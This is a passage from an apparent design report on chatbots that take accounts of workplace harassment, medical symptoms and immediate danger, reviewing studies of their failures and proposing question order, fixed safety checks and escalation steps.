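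Spot began as a free tool for individuals. Its makers later added a version for employers, who had to promise to follow up on reports within ten business days, according to VentureBeat's *Spot launches workplace harassment bot for internal company use*. Employees who used this version had a better chance of an answer but less control over their reports. They couldn't delete a report after sending it, and the employer could keep it indefinitely. Spot's makers don't seem to have announced a sale or closure, and it is unclear whether the service still takes reports.

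The chatbot in SaferSpace, a British app for workplaces and universities, names the abuse immediately when asked. Euronews Next reports that when a user describes a boss who makes lewd suggestions and brushes up against them, then asks whether this is sexual harassment, the chatbot replies, "Yes, this would likely be considered sexual harassment." The answer is sensible, but it comes before the user has given a fuller account, so anything they add will describe what they now believe to be sexual harassment.

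Other research tests the advice chatbots give people who can already name the abuse. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) put questions about spyware, tracking and hijacked accounts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for victims of partner violence. Experts rated 268 answers and found 86 per cent lacking in accuracy, completeness or safety. Answers often failed to warn victims that changing a setting could provoke the abuser, or to tell them to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence. The specialist chatbots did no better than the general ones.

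These models are now old, and Prakash and colleagues did not test the reasoning models of the time. Their prompt for the general models also said that the user was a victim of partner abuse, so the study can't show how a model responds to someone who writes only "my boyfriend always seems to know where I am". It does show that the information a system gives after someone describes abuse can be dangerous too. An intake system should use short, fixed texts that specialists have checked, rather than let a model make up advice for each person.

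### Whether the system should offer a name

Supporters of offering a name can point to Carmita Wood, who lost money because nobody could give her the right words. Ruth Sparkes, who co-founded SaferSpace, told Euronews Next that not knowing whether something counts as sexual harassment is one of the main reasons people don't report it. Naming can also reach many people at once. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman explained how she had won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories.

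Spot's researchers reviewed 18 years of studies and found different barriers to reporting. In a summary for The Conversation, they write that people didn't know how to complain, feared retaliation, didn't want to reveal personal matters, and worried about trust and confidentiality. They don't list uncertainty about whether to call the experience harassment. This is weaker evidence against Sparkes than it looks, because studies of why people don't report harassment are unlikely to include people who don't think of their experience as harassment.

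The case against offering a name for what happened is strongest while the person is still describing it, because a label, like any other leading reply, can shape what they remember. The label may also be wrong, since the system has only a few sentences to go on.

A correct label can also hurt, as it did the woman in Mayer and colleagues' study whose friend said "rape" before she was ready. Sparkes had a similar experience after her boss grabbed her by the jacket and shouted at her. A colleague reported it to the personnel department, and Sparkes felt that she had lost her power over what happened next. She concludes that people need better tools, but her experience is equally a reason to let people decide for themselves when to call something a complaint.

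The evidence is mixed on whether naming an experience helps people recover. Wilson and Miller describe some studies in which women who called their experience rape had more symptoms of trauma, some in which they had fewer difficulties, and some that found no difference. Women are more likely to use the word after a violent attack, so it is hard to separate the effect of the word from that of the violence. Nobody should push a label on someone as a form of treatment.

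The system should take the person's account first and then offer information about their rights, stating clearly that this information comes from the system. This order removes most of the conflict, because people need to know their rights before they decide what to do, but not before they say what happened. Withholding the information altogether would be unfair, since the employee would have to guess at rules that the employer already knows, and it would favour people who can afford a lawyer.

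This order doesn't protect everything the person says, because they will probably talk to a caseworker later, after reading the definitions. But a dated first account lets everyone see what they said before they read the definitions.

### The order applied to the supervisor message

The system first asks for the employee's own account, using open and cued invitations. If the employee says "It's not really harassment, I suppose," the system doesn't correct the statement or ask the employee to defend it.

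When the employee has nothing to add, the system can say, "Everyone who reports a problem with a manager gets the next question. You can skip it. Has anyone at work touched you in a way you didn't want?" It asks to hear more if the answer is yes, and moves on without rephrasing the question if the answer is no. It doesn't need to ask whether anyone has treated the employee worse for saying no to something, because the employee has already described shift changes that began after the refusal.

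The system then saves the account with the time and asks, "Would you like to see which company policies might apply? Some complaints have time limits, and that page explains them." The employee can decline and come back later. Mentioning the time limits here means that someone who isn't ready for the definitions still learns that waiting could cost them something. If the employee accepts, an imagined employer might show this:

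> We have saved your account in your own words. The information below comes from company policy. Nobody has decided whether any of it applies to you. Our harassment policy covers unwanted sexual behaviour and treating someone worse because they said no to it. Our working hours policy lets you ask for someone other than your supervisor to review your shifts. You don't have to choose a policy or use either policy's name. A caseworker will read your report either way. Anything you add now will appear below your account, and the report will show that you had read this page first.

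The page describes two policies because describing only harassment would suggest that the system had already decided what happened. Everyone who reports a problem with a manager sees the same text, so it can't contain a guess about this supervisor's motives. The sentence about saying no is still likely to catch the employee's attention, and it should, because it describes a protection they may not have known about. The system has already saved the account they gave before reading it.

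Some people will ask "Is this harassment?" in their first message. Refusing to discuss the question would frustrate them, and they might take it as a "no". The system can answer, "This system can't decide that, but it can show you the company's definition. You can read it now, or write down what happened first, so that your account is in your own words. Which would you prefer?" If they want the definition first, the system should show it and record that they read it before writing their account.

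After reading the page, the employee may write, "So it is harassment." The system adds this below the account and leaves the earlier doubt unchanged. The two statements need not be a contradiction, because people often change their minds about what to call an experience as they learn more. Keeping the statements in order lets the caseworker see what the employee read between them.

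## Taking symptoms: what clinical triage chatbots collect and miss

People describing symptoms, like people describing abuse, often don't know which details matter and may have no name for what they feel. Doctors learn to draw these details out, but decades of research on consultations have found that many doctors interrupt patients before they finish. A chatbot doesn't have other patients waiting, so it can let people finish, but it can lose the same details in other ways.

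### How doctors cut the account short

In a 1984 book, Elliot Mishler argued that patients and doctors bring different stories to a consultation, and that doctors far too often interrupt the patient's story in favour of a medical version, as Bokhour and Cutrona recall in *Time to Listen More and Talk Less*. A team led by Naykky Singh Ospina later measured interruptions in recordings of 112 American consultations. Doctors drew out what the patient wanted to discuss in only 40 of the consultations (36 per cent), according to the American Optometric Association's *Asking what's up can help align doctors and patients*. In two-thirds of those 40, the doctor interrupted the answer, after a median of 11 seconds. Primary care doctors asked about the patient's concerns in 49 per cent of visits and other specialists in 20 per cent, the medical journal CMAJ reports. Some of that gap may be harmless,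 since specialists often have a referral letter giving the reason for the visit.

The 11 seconds may also sound worse than they are. In *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Mohammed and Yeung (2019) point out that uninterrupted patients took a median of six seconds to state their concern. By their reasoning, at least half of the interrupted patients had already stated theirs. But patients with short answers are the most likely to finish before being interrupted, so we can't infer from the six-second median how long the others needed.

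Doctors also tend to stop at the first problem. *Doctor-patient communication*, an article on patients' perceptions, cites research by Kim Marvel and others in which doctors usually redirected patients after the first concern and asked for the complete list of concerns in only 28 per cent of visits. Once the conversation had focused on one concern, the chance of returning to the others was 8 per cent. Asking "Anything else?" until the patient had nothing to add took about six seconds longer.

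The wording of a follow-up question can affect whether patients raise their other concerns. UCLA Health's *'Some' difference in bedside manner reduces patients' unmet needs* describes a trial led by the sociologist John Heritage, in which 224 patients listed their ailments before seeing the doctor. After a patient described the first problem, some doctors asked "Is there anything else you want to address in your visit today?" and others said "something else". Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 53 per cent answered yes to "anything" and 90 per cent to "something". Asking with "something" eliminated about three-quarters of cases of patients leaving with an unmet concern, while asking with "anything" did no better than asking neither question. The extra question did not lengthen the visits.

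A chatbot can easily copy that wording. "Something else" suggests that there may be more to say but names no symptom, so it is unlikely to put one into the account. The trial is a reason to doubt the closing question recommended earlier, "What else, if anything, would you like to add?", although the doctors in it asked yes-or-no questions, aloud and face to face. "Is there something else you want to tell us about?" seems better for symptoms, though the gentler wording is still preferable for an account of abuse. The doctors asked as soon as the patient had presented the first problem, and that timing is also worth copying. A chatbot that waits until the end of a long questionnaire will be asking someone who is tired of answering.

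### Three designs

Chatbots and apps that collect symptoms differ mainly in how much they let the patient say. Limbic Access is a commercial chatbot that refers people to talking therapy in England's National Health Service. AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental system for medical conversations.

| Design | What the patient answers | What happens to free text | What the clinician receives |
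|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based symptom checker | Set questions about a symptom from a list | At most, the software uses it to find a match in the list | Often nothing, because the advice goes to the patient |
| Hybrid (Limbic Access) | Questions about eligibility, a request to describe symptoms, and standard questionnaires | The software collects it beside the scores | A structured report with a risk level, likely problems and scores |
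| Free conversation (AMIE) | Questions that the model composes from earlier answers | It stays in the transcript | The transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses |

A rule-based symptom checker must first match the complaint to a listed symptom. The match determines which questions come next, and the answers lead to advice such as staying at home, seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. This makes the checker predictable, so everyone who reports chest pain gets the same questions about danger signs. But a detail with no rule attached can't affect the result, however much it matters to the patient.

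*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies of self-triage, the decision about whether and where to seek care. Individual symptom checkers, not all of them rule-based, chose the right level of urgency in 11.5 to 90 per cent of cases. Language models scored 57.8 to 76 per cent, and laypeople without help averaged 47.3 to 62.4 per cent. The table shows average accuracy at each level of urgency.

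| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

These averages come from different studies with different cases, and the language models are old, so small gaps mean little. The low self-care scores suggest that the models rarely told people to stay at home. Scores varied widely even for a single app. The symptom checker Symptomate scored 11.5 per cent in one study and 77.8 per cent in another.

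For intake, the greater problem is how researchers entered the cases. Most used invented, clear-cut descriptions, some from textbooks, and in some studies medical professionals entered them. Only three of the 14 studies of symptom checkers had patients enter their own symptoms, and none of the studies of language models did. The review is therefore a fair guide to how the software handles a tidy list of symptoms, but a much weaker guide to what happens when someone has to turn a strange feeling into an item on that list.

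### Limbic Access: questionnaires with a text box

Limbic Access first checks that the person is eligible and takes their contact details. These are enough for a referral, and the chatbot then asks whether the person would like to add clinical information. About 97 per cent do. They describe their symptoms in free text and fill in standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also infers the most likely diagnoses and adds questionnaires on specific anxiety disorders when the diagnosis is uncertain.

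The clinician's report begins with the level of risk, followed by the inferred main and secondary problems, what the patient expects from support, which symptoms cross a clinical threshold, the condition the patient named as the main concern, and the scores. Mircea and colleagues do not list the patient's own description among the contents. An earlier paper by the company's researchers states that all the information goes into the referral record, so a clinician may be able to find the description there. But a busy clinician will see an inferred diagnosis before any of the words that led to it.

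That earlier paper, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), compared 21,568 patients who referred themselves through Limbic Access with 43,294 who came to the same provider's nine services by telephone, web form, a doctor's referral or another route.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
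| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are believable, because clinicians who already have the questionnaire scores don't need to spend the appointment collecting them. It is much harder to attribute the doubled recovery rate to a referral form. Patients chose their own route, and those who chose the chatbot had milder problems on average. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, but they measured it by the level of treatment each patient was assigned, which the chatbot's information may itself have influenced. They had no demographic data on patients who didn't use the chatbot. The difference in recovery remained after they adjusted for waiting times,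 dropouts and changes of treatment. They take this to suggest an independent benefit, but it also means that the obvious ways better intake could help don't account for the result. People willing to answer a long series of questions online may already have been readier for therapy.

Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such differences, but they cite another of their studies, in which services that adopted the chatbot improved their overall recovery rates compared with similar services that had not. If the chatbot had only attracted the patients most likely to recover, a service's overall rate should not have changed. This is a good argument, but that study also comes from the company. Some of the researchers developed and sell the product, and nobody assigned patients to a route at random.

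A second comparison used only chatbot patients. The 20,860 who gave full clinical information had a higher recovery rate than the 686 who did not (58.7 per cent against 46.9 per cent). But only 153 of those without full information finished treatment, and they may have held back because they were short of time or found the subject painful. Of 32 former patients who tested the chatbot, 12 found the number of questions large and potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally difficult. Feedback from more than 42,000 real users contained no such complaints, though people who gave up halfway were presumably less likely to send feedback.

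Mircea and colleagues asked 131 clinicians to compare assessments with and without the chatbot's information. The clinicians felt better about the assessments that had it and found them easier and less demanding. They knew which assessments had the information, and their answers describe their own experience. Rollwage and colleagues concede that the information was "fairly generic" and of limited use for problems other than depression and general anxiety. Neither study checked whether the chatbot's report matched what the patient had meant.

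### AMIE: a free conversation under supervision

AMIE first builds rapport and asks for the main complaint. It then chooses questions based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information still missing, rather than following a questionnaire. Before it offers any possible diagnosis, it summarises its understanding and invites corrections. The patient can keep asking questions for as long as they want.

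In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 adults who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. A doctor watched on a shared screen, ready to stop the chat if there was a risk of harm, serious distress or a request to end it. No chat had to be stopped, but the doctor stepped in with a remark three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. After each chat, the doctor went over any errors with the patient.

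The researchers measured these safety stops, the quality of the conversations, what patients and clinicians thought of them, and the quality of AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases, and its top choice matched it in 56 per cent. Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as those of the patients' clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The diagnostic figures may be slightly too high, because the clinicians had AMIE's list before they saw the patient, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases analysed.

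Brodeur and colleagues do not measure how faithfully the summary keeps the patient's words. A summary could turn "my chest goes tight" into "chest pain" without affecting any safety stop or diagnostic score. Sending the full transcript protects against this if someone reads it. In 16 of 60 survey responses, clinicians said they had no chance to look at either the transcript or the summary before the appointment.

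The study also left out many of the people whose accounts are hardest to classify. Patients needed a single main complaint, English as their primary language and a device other than a mobile phone. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded complaints about mental health. Even so, two patients had to leave the study during the chat because they really wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had one related to mental health. Free conversation with AMIE brought out concerns that the booking system had missed, a benefit that none of its accuracy scores measure.

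### What patients leave out and models don't ask

AMIE's developers built it to take a history, but most people who ask an AI about a symptom use a general chatbot, where the division of labour is much less clear. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten written medical scenarios and asked what kind of care each scenario called for and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

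When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

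Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and people often left it out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with a gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, and the model did not obtain these details. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light, but only one of them wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

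These participants worked from a written description of the case. A real patient has to work out what to report from how they feel, while frightened or in pain, and may well leave out more. But real patients have a stronger reason to persist than someone paid £2.25.

The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with human participants and current models. The closest is a small test from July 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, in which Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four opening messages like those patients type, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. This does much the same damage as a doctor's interruption, because someone who reads three paragraphs about bland food may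 close the chat believing they only have food poisoning.

The patient in that case first blamed food poisoning but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. Hua and colleagues also ran the case with a simulated patient who revealed facts only when asked. Without special instructions, one of the three models uncovered the diabetes before the script disclosed the skipped insulin. The researchers then told the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. With this instruction, all 12 first replies to the fixed scripts held back home-care advice, but none of the three models uncovered the simulated patient's diabetes in time. Once told of the skipped insulin, every model identified the danger.

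The test is tiny, with one run for each combination and no human patients, so it can't give a failure rate. It does suggest that the problem Bean and colleagues found persists in newer models than the ones they tested. It also shows how taking symptoms differs from interviewing a witness. A witness usually knows that the man with the knife matters, but a patient may not realise that last week's long car journey could be connected to a sore calf, and an open invitation won't bring out a fact that the person thinks is irrelevant. After the free account, a clinical system therefore needs to ask a short, fixed list of questions about long-term illness, regular medicines, pregnancy, recent operations and travel. Ordinary code should make sure that every patient is asked them, since an instruction to the model was not enough.

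People will put up with clarifying questions from a health chatbot if they notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of Google studies in which people asked about their own health. In the largest, with 130 participants, an ordinary Gemini model asked nothing in 90 per cent of its first replies. A version built to ask clarifying questions did so in 88 per cent, and participants found it more helpful and better fitted to their situation, though they were no keener to use it again. In an earlier interview study, almost nobody answered the model's questions, because they were scattered through long answers and looked rhetorical. An intake chatbot should therefore send a question by itself. The researchers measured satisfaction, not whether anyone got the right care.

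Specialists still seem to interview patients better than models do, at least in simulation. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, eight experts and 14 trainees conducted psychiatric interviews in a virtual hospital. The experts scored higher than the best model for professional interviewing (4.25 against 3.72) and slightly higher for their notes. The best model scored higher for expressed empathy, which a patient could easily mistake for thoroughness.

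### Symptoms without a medical name

Some complaints are hard to match to a symptom list because the patient isn't using medical vocabulary. Anthropologists use the term "idioms of distress" for the ways people in a particular culture express suffering, often through the body. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe talk of *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", which can cover worry, low mood and physical complaints. In parts of Latin America, *nervios* ("nerves") can mean anything from trembling and headaches to a life that has become unbearable. English has its own idioms, such as "a heavy heart" or "a stomach in knots".

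Software can take an idiom of distress literally and refer someone with a "heavy heart" to cardiology, or it can translate the phrase into a diagnosis and lose what the person was trying to convey. Translating it as "anxiety" is presumptuous, and risky because the person may also have a physical illness. The safest response is to ask what the phrase means to the person: "You said you have been thinking too much. What is that like for you?" None of the trials described here tested how well a chatbot handles such phrases, and the AMIE study's rules on language and mental health would have excluded many of the people who use them.

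When a patient has symptoms in several parts of the body, a checker that starts by asking for the main symptom makes the patient choose, and the choice can hide the pattern. The patient with diabetes was vomiting, thirsty and tired, had belly pain and was breathing oddly. Any of these could be trivial, and a person who picked "vomiting" from a list would get questions about food. The system should let people list everything that feels wrong before it follows up on any one symptom, and ask what began first and what tends to happen together.

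Many patients also play their symptoms down. In the baseline test, all three models responded to the opening "Maybe pulled it", a guess about the cause, with home care for a strained muscle. All three gave warnings and asked questions when the opening was "chest hurt", which sounded alarming and offered no harmless explanation. Other people's reassurance can have a similar effect. In a test of ChatGPT Health, remarks by family or friends moved borderline cases towards less urgent care, although *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the setup of such tests affects their results. A system should record the explanation as the patient's own, then ask the same questions it would have asked without it.

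### "My chest goes tight when I see his car"

The employee's sentence combines most of these problems: the bodily feeling is ambiguous, the lost sleep is a second symptom, and the writer tends to play things down.

A rule-based checker would probably match it to chest pain and ask about breathlessness and pain in the arm. Those are sensible questions, but the checker would leave out the car because no rule uses it. A hybrid tool like Limbic Access could keep the sentence in its text box. Its standard questionnaires would pick up the bad nights, since the PHQ-9 has a question about sleep, but neither that nor the GAD-7 asks about a tight chest or what sets it off. The report might then name an anxiety disorder as the likely problem, when the employee may have good reason to be afraid. In a free conversation, the model could ask about the heart and the car, and the transcript would keep both,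 but what reached the clinician would still depend on the summary.

Human clinicians also lose details like the car. *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, a study of psychiatric intake interviews, describes how clinicians asked routine questions instead of responding to what patients had disclosed, which usually moved the conversation to medical facts. "How long does the tightness last?" is one such question. It is worth asking, but asking it straight after the employee's sentence changes the subject from the supervisor to the chest.

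If the employee's chest isn't tight now and nothing else suggests an emergency, a clinic's system could begin with "Tell me about the last time your chest went tight," which lets the employee describe the feeling and the situation together. It could then ask, "When else, if ever, does it happen?" Answering "on the stairs" would make a heart problem more likely, but "never" wouldn't rule one out, because emotional stress can also bring on angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The system would then ask the fixed questions about illnesses and medicines, followed by "Is there something else you want to tell us about?"

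An employer's system should ask much less. Nobody in Employee Relations can assess a chest symptom, and the employee may not want the company to know which medicines they take. The system should ask whether the employee's chest is tight now, tell them how to reach a health service, and return to the complaint.

Any system that takes the account should leave the cause of the tightness blank and quote the employee's nine-word sentence in the summary, so that a clinician with no time to read the transcript will still see it.

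## When to interrupt the account because of immediate danger

Closed questions should come first only when someone may be in danger now. The person may have mentioned a symptom that could be an emergency, thoughts of suicide, a violent person nearby or a child at risk. An open question is too slow here because the person could answer it at length without giving the one fact that matters.

A closed question also does less harm here than elsewhere, as long as it is about the present. "Does your chest feel tight now?" is unlikely to change someone's memory of earlier events. "Did he threaten you?" could change it, and the answer wouldn't show whether the person is safe now.

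### An ambulance call that became an argument

In January 1984, a man in Dallas phoned for an ambulance for his stepmother, who was having trouble breathing. A fire department nurse who screened emergency calls asked him questions that he found pointless. *The simple words that save lives*, a BBC article reprinted by BusinessGhana, quotes part of the call. When the nurse wanted to speak to the patient, the man said she seemed incoherent. The nurse asked why, he replied, "How the hell do I know?", and the nurse told him off for swearing. The department sent an ambulance only after he argued with two employees for several minutes, according to The Hereford Brand (1984), a Texas newspaper. His stepmother was dead when it arrived. The department fired the nurse and suspended the screening programme.

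Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) analysed this single call in *When words fail* and argue that what words achieve depends on where they come in a conversation and how the other person treats them. A fire surgeon cited by BusinessGhana said that an address and a report that someone had stopped breathing should have been enough to get the largest possible response. The caller gave both in the middle of a quarrel and did not get an ambulance.

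The sociologist Tanya Stivers told the BBC that callers sometimes think they need to give the right answers to get help. The nurse asked whether the man was in a house or an apartment, which determines what kind of stretcher the crew brings, but he had no way of knowing why it mattered. Call-takers now usually tell callers as soon as an ambulance is on its way, then carry on with their questions.

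A chatbot could easily put off alerting anyone until it has finished its questions. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) analyses a fatal emergency call in which details such as the caller's identity and location kept obscuring the possible danger. Emergency services need a location, but they can learn most other details after sending help. A relevant question can also come too early. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* describes a call-taker who cut off a request for help to ask a scripted question about breathing. A chatbot should at least let the person finish the sentence.

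### Danger that goes unnoticed

The opposite error is to miss the danger. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) tested models on suicide and self-harm, partner violence, and substance misuse. They surveyed 180 people who had experienced one of these and turned each person's answers into a short case description. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the right kind of risk every time. GPT-4's severity rating matched the person's own in 84 per cent of cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet's did in 81 per cent. Agreement was lowest for suicide and self-harm.

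This test was easier than intake because each description described one main kind of risk in clear prose. All of them included a risk, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would raise a false alarm.

The researchers then built a system from several copies of GPT-4o. One talked to the user, another watched for signs of risk, and a third took over with a set list of questions when the second found any. Research assistants role-played 40 cases, usually revealing the danger only after a few messages. The system asked all the required questions about suicide and self-harm, 95 per cent of those about partner violence and 87 per cent of those about substance misuse.

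The missed questions matter more than the averages. When one simulated user wrote that they didn't feel safe in the relationship, the chatbot offered sympathy and asked what might help, but never finished asking about the danger. When others said they no longer used drugs or alcohol, it didn't ask when they had stopped. It treated partial answers as complete. These models are old, but ordinary code should still keep track of the safety questions, as it should of the fixed medical questions.

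People often signal danger indirectly. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that chatbots do much worse when signs of risk are indirect or spread over several messages. In one study they review, chatbots responded inappropriately at least a fifth of the time to indirect messages, such as one that mentioned a lost job and then asked about tall bridges. Chatbots have also missed plain statements. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* recounts how a user posing as a child told an older chatbot about being raped. The chatbot replied that this showed how much the child cared about connection, which it called "really kind of beautiful".

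Recognising the danger isn't enough if no person learns of it. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 and had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether telling one of them would have saved her. But an intake system shouldn't assume that someone else already knows about the danger, even if the person is in treatment.

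### The interruption, step by step

1. The system decides whether to ask or to alert someone first. If the person clearly states a present danger, such as "he's outside with a knife", it alerts the caseworker on duty at once and asks its question afterwards. If the danger is only possible, it asks first.
2. It asks one short question about the present and gives the reason: "Before you go on, we need to check that you are safe."
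3. It tells the person what will happen next, including what happens if they don't answer. For example, "If you don't reply, the caseworker on duty will read what you have written."
4. If the answer suggests danger, or there is no answer, it alerts a named person on duty. It shows the emergency number straight away if the person may need it.
5. It returns to the account by quoting the person's last words on the subject, and lets them carry on or stop.

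The table gives an example for each kind of danger.

| Possible danger | What the person might write | First question | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency | "My chest goes tight" | "Does your chest feel tight now?" | The emergency services, then the caseworker on duty |
| Suicide | "They'd be better off without me" | "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?" | A clinician or trained counsellor on duty |
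| Violent person nearby | "He'll be back any minute" | "Is it safe for you to keep writing?" | The caseworker on duty, and the police if someone's life is at risk |
| Child at risk | "He's started on my son too" | "Is your son in danger right now?" | The person responsible for child protection |

The suicide question comes from the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a short tool that clinicians use. The question is blunt, but training programmes for laypeople also teach them to ask directly. A reassuring answer to any of these questions makes action less urgent but does not rule out the need for it, since a child who is safe this evening may still need protection tomorrow.

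A single bleak word shouldn't prompt a safety question. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a company's trial of its mental health chatbot, Sona. Sona responds to any direct mention of suicide, but asks a safety question about indirect signs, such as hopelessness or giving away possessions, only when several occur together. This seems a reasonable rule for intake, although the trial didn't compare it with any other.

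The trial also shows how hard the fourth step is. On average, clinicians began trying to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert. In the first phase they reached 25 of 81 people (31 per cent), and in the second, when they also sent text messages, 73 of 172 (42 per cent). Eight of the 50 alerts that came from conversations arrived at the weekend, when no clinician was on duty. An intake system should therefore ask early how to reach the person, and it must not promise a call when nobody is available to make one.

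Some of the people clinicians reached were surprised by the call, even though they remembered a notice that someone might phone. One suggested giving the notice its own page at sign-up. The system should also repeat the notice when it raises the alert, because people may not expect an earlier one to lead to a call.

Developers can test this before anyone is in danger. *DispatchMAS*, a simulation of emergency calls, includes callers who resist questions and scores the AI dispatcher partly on how well it explains why it is asking them.

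### What false alarms cost

Even an excellent detector will raise many false alarms if danger is rare. Glasner and colleagues tested their detector, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations labelled by experts. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and only two of 309 that contained no warning signs. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people who use an intake system are actively suicidal. At the same rates, the detector would flag those 100 and about 64 others, so almost two in five alerts would be false. The real share of false alerts would probably be higher, because the 309 conversations included no borderline ones.

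A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a caseworker's time, but it may also leave the person unwilling to continue their account. Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, some because they had no access to a professional and others because they feared burdening someone. None of them reported using a crisis line that a chatbot had recommended, according to Zuromski and colleagues, and some found the recommendation distressing. People who chose a chatbot because they couldn't face a human may easily take a hotline number as a dismissal.

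Ending the conversation is worse. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* describes models that broke off high-risk conversations without explanation and left users feeling abandoned. When the system built by Vowels and colleagues finds a clear risk, it also closes the conversation after showing contact details. At intake, closing the conversation would lose the rest of the account just when someone most needs to read it.

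Some evidence suggests that a crisis message needn't drive people away. In the Sona trial, everyone whose questionnaire suggested suicidal thoughts saw a message with crisis numbers. Of the 56 people in the first phase whom clinicians never reached, 48 later had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. In the second phase, 55 of 99 did. But these people had joined a study, and most had seen the message after a questionnaire, not halfway through a painful story. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop describing abuse when a hotline message appears.

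For now, the best approach is to set a lower threshold for a caseworker's second look than for interrupting the person. If a report contains a doubtful phrase, the system can move the report to the top of the caseworkers' pile once the person sends it, without showing a message. It should show the hotline number only to people who ask for it or whose answer suggests danger. Chatbots don't reliably make this distinction, and in a test of ChatGPT Health the crisis messages were inconsistent.

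Some people who are in danger will refuse help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots suggested outside help at first. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always still suggested it after the tenth refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first, though the Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe. The chatbots asked what was keeping the user from seeking outside help in only 2 per cent of the replies that urged it.

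The system should ask once, "What, if anything, would make it hard to call them?" The person may fear a hospital stay or have no privacy. Zuromski and colleagues report that finding and addressing such obstacles has shown promise outside chatbots, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do it. After one attempt to address the obstacle, the system should leave the number on the screen and let the person return to the account. If the answer showed a present danger, the alert to the person on duty should remain active.

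The wording of the offer may matter too. Recordings of British police negotiators, described by BusinessGhana, suggest that people in crisis often reject an invitation to "talk" but respond better to "speak". There is no harm in asking, "Would you like to speak to someone now?"

### When someone else can see the screen

All these steps become riskier if an abuser can read the device. A large red box about domestic violence may be visible from across the room. The question "Is it safe for you to keep writing?" reveals less, and the person can answer it with one tap. The button that leaves the page should stay in the same place on every screen and immediately open something dull, such as a weather forecast, without a confirmation prompt. The saved draft should need a code to reopen, because an abuser may press the back button.

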